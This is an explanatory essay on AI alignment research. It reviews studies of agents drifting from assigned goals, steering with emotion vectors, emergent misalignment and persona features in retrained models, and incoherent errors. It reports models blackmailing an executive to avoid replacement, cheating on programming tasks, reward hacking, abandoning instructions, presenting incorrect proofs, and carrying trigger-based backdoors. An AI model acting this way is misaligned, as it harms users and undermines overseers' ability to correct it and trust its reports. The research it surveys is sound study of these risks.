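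### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Researchers who study goal drift measure agents' choices. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and no investment served both. The agent then received emails and news reports that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

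The drift score compares each agent with an agent under no pressure:

drift = share of budget invested as instructed without pressure − share invested as instructed under pressure

If the first share is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, drift is 0.2. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal".

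In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions later, then switch back. This tested whether a means can turn into an end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, switched back almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to leave the old investments unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

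To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents then drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Agents could copy that pattern without having come to value profit.

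A changed belief could also explain some of the drift. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that had wanted to be helpful all along might conclude from such a message that profit was now the helpful choice. The models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked at the end which one they were following. They may have come to prefer that goal, or they may have been mistaken about which goal they had been given. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in instructions, not goals the models might have acquired in training.

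Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation and found that, over 30 rounds of pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted notably. But when other models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through, with the record of its drift in their context, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

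The failures look different on close examination. Some models, including a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting, usually identified the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. They put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones. That resembles the gap between belief and action that Okcu and colleagues tried to measure, and it is better evidence of a performance problem than of a new goal. GPT-5 mini seems simply to have misunderstood the task. It struggled until it was told explicitly that the whole budget included shares it already held, and then it followed the instructions consistently.

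Menon and colleagues also changed the agent's instructions halfway through, from profit to emissions, and left its own earlier work in its context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. They may not have registered the change, since the researchers edited the original text without announcing it, so this result need not mean that they had become attached to profit.

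### When the pressure matches what a model already favours

If drift were only imitation or confusion, agents should drift equally easily in any direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write software. The instructions favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and comments in the code argued for the opposite. Each agent did 12 tasks in a run, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

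When the instructions favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke its instructions more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely drifted from security towards speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted more towards privacy than towards data use, whereas Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, drifted away from privacy.

These results bear on priorities more directly than the investment studies do, because researchers could swap the two values and compare. GPT-5 mini seems to give security enough weight to override an instruction once something in its surroundings supports it. But the comments also gave the agent new information. According to one, outside auditors had found a serious privacy violation and the legal department now forbade the practice. An agent that believed this could have broken its original instructions to obey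 the company. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell the agent that the comment is out of date. If it still anonymises the data, a preference for privacy becomes more likely.

Some violations may not reflect priorities. Even when nobody argued for security, GPT-5 mini and Grok sometimes violated an instruction to write passwords into the code. A second model that checked for deliberate violations did not find matching evidence of intent, so Saebo and colleagues suspect the agents had just failed to carry out the instruction.

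Agents can also simply break down on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes gets stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns aren't clearly linked to how full the model's context is. An agent that makes money in nine runs and collapses in the tenth has more likely lost track of the task than stopped wanting to make money.

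### Turning up "desperation"

Researchers can also apply something like pressure inside the model by steering it, which means adding a pattern to its activations while it works. To find such patterns, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as desperation.

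They first tested stated preferences by having the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point rise means that an activity previously chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77% of the time. This is a change in the model's stated priorities, unless steering changed its beliefs about what the activity involved.

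Anthropic's summary of the paper also describes a test in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases across a set of such tests. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Steering had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly.

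A higher rate of blackmail doesn't show that the model had a new goal. Steering might have increased the weight it gave to avoiding replacement, made its situation seem more urgent, or weakened whatever usually held it back. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, which gives some support to the last explanation. Under strong steering with "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. It may still have been trying to avoid replacement and planned badly, or it may have begun to act like someone who wanted revenge.

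Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, questions whether the vectors represent emotions in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026). Peiris suggests that they may partly track situations that people describe in emotional language, such as having few options left. On that reading, steering with the "desperate" vector is more like giving the model a false belief about its circumstances than like changing its values.

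Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Desperation rose before the model cheated, but in other tests positive emotions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. When the model faced a statement it couldn't prove, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that this would be odd if the vectors were emotions but natural if they tracked the situation of presenting finished work. But people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so the example is weaker than it looks. Peiris also proposes a better test, measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid its rule-breaking. If they stay flat while features for concealment are active, emotions don't explain that misconduct.

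Even if the vectors do represent emotions, they may not work as fear works in a trauma survivor. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors alter the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation, which is what defines emotion in animals. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the model's activations. The model can look back at emotional text earlier in the conversation, but a new conversation starts without that text.

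### Narrow training with broad effects

After retraining, every conversation begins with the new weights, so a fresh conversation no longer shows how the model behaved before. Developers can still compare the new model with a saved copy of the old one. If the two behave differently in the same fresh conversations, retraining caused the difference. But a model's goals, beliefs and abilities all depend on its weights, so the comparison doesn't show which of them changed.

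The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't disclose the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who were bored.

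There are at least three ways to explain this:

- The model has a new goal, such as causing harm, which it now pursues wherever it can.
- The model has adopted a different character. It learned to write as many kinds of people from the text it was first trained on, and it now answers as a malicious or careless one instead of a helpful assistant.
- The model has a new belief about what the situation calls for. It now takes requests to come from people who want bad answers, or treats bad answers as the expected ones.

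Whether a model has a new goal or a new character depends partly on how we define having a goal. On Dennett's definition, a model that answered every question as a villain would have a villain's goals. A stricter definition would also require something in the model to pursue those goals when it was writing as someone else.

### Changing how the examples are framed

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Writing flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the effect. It also mattered whether the code implied a malicious assistant who slips flaws into a stranger's program or a helpful one who supplies examples for a class.

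MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found much the same in a more realistic setting. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. When its training instructions said cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

A new character and a new belief each explain these results well. A new goal can also explain them if a model learns to want harm only from malicious examples, but then the framing of the examples, rather than the act they show, determines which goal it learns.

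The retrained model in Betley and colleagues' study misbehaved more often when it had to answer in a format that looked like code, as in its training, which suggests that a belief about its situation caused the misbehaviour. Yet it also misbehaved in ordinary conversation, so the belief would have to be very general. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model clearly that the user wants safe and honest help. If the model had been mistaken about what the user wanted, it should then stop misbehaving, while a model with a malicious character might continue. The test would not be conclusive, because the same statement could also prompt the model to change character.

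### Features inside the retrained model

Evidence from inside the models supports the idea of a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) broke down retrained models' activations into simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally most active on text by or about morally questionable characters. This feature helps cause the misconduct, since strengthening it made the original model misbehave and weakening it made retrained models behave better.

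But Peiris's objection to the emotion vectors also applies here. A feature that is active when villains speak could represent the villain or the kind of situation in which villains tend to speak.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow training. The training shifted activations in fairly similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. This suggests that a single change underlies both the narrow and the broad misconduct, but that change could be a new goal, character or belief.

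Two of their other findings fit less well with the idea that the model gained a new goal. First, the model misbehaved on a broad range of questions but did so unevenly, whereas a model that aimed to cause harm would presumably do so whenever it could. An agent with a new goal could also behave unevenly, however, if it saw better opportunities in some questions than in others. Second, the original model's activations on a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how badly the retrained model would answer it, so the training seems to have drawn on existing tendencies.

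### Reversal by further training

Wang and colleagues also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour. This could mean that the old goals had survived, just as a patient's interests may have survived an illness if they return after treatment. If the model had only switched to a different character, a little training could switch it back.

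But training on a few thousand examples had caused the misconduct, and a goal that is easy to install may be easy to remove. A fairer comparison would give the same retraining to a similar model that had never learned to behave as a helpful assistant. If that model needed far more than a few hundred examples to reach the same standard, the misaligned model must have kept much of what it had learned before. This would show that its old dispositions were easy to recover, but not that they were guiding it while it misbehaved.

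Further training may also fail to correct misconduct that appears only in special circumstances. Betley and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular marker. Without the marker, these models seemed normal, so developers could test one in any number of fresh conversations and find nothing wrong.

Overall, the evidence fits a change of character better than a new, stable goal of causing harm. It doesn't clearly distinguish a change of character from a new belief about what the situation calls for, and the two may occur together. For example, a person who thinks everyone around him wants to hear cruel jokes may start to take on the character of a cruel comedian.

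### Wrong goals and incoherent errors

A model that gives a harmful answer one time in five may also have no settled aim at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They give it the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

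Suppose the travel program should get passengers to a meeting at noon. One copy always gets them there at two o'clock. Its bias is 2 hours and its variance is 0, so its error is 4 and its incoherence is 0. Another copy gets them there at two o'clock half the time and at ten o'clock the other half. Their average arrival time is noon, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4. Its error is also 4, but its incoherence is 1.

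Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. In one family of models, larger models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

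Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this could reverse if developers reward the wrong thing in training, because a capable model would then pursue it consistently.

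Low incoherence can result from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. The copy that always arrives at two o'clock, for example, may have the wrong time zone. A model with high incoherence may still be pursuing a goal. Suppose a retrained model gives a harmful answer to one question 20% of the time, and researchers count a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The average is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. A model whose errors follow no pattern would get this score, but so would one that plays a villain in every fifth conversation and consistently pursues the villain's aims there. Researchers can tell these two apart only by checking whether the harmful answers share an aim.
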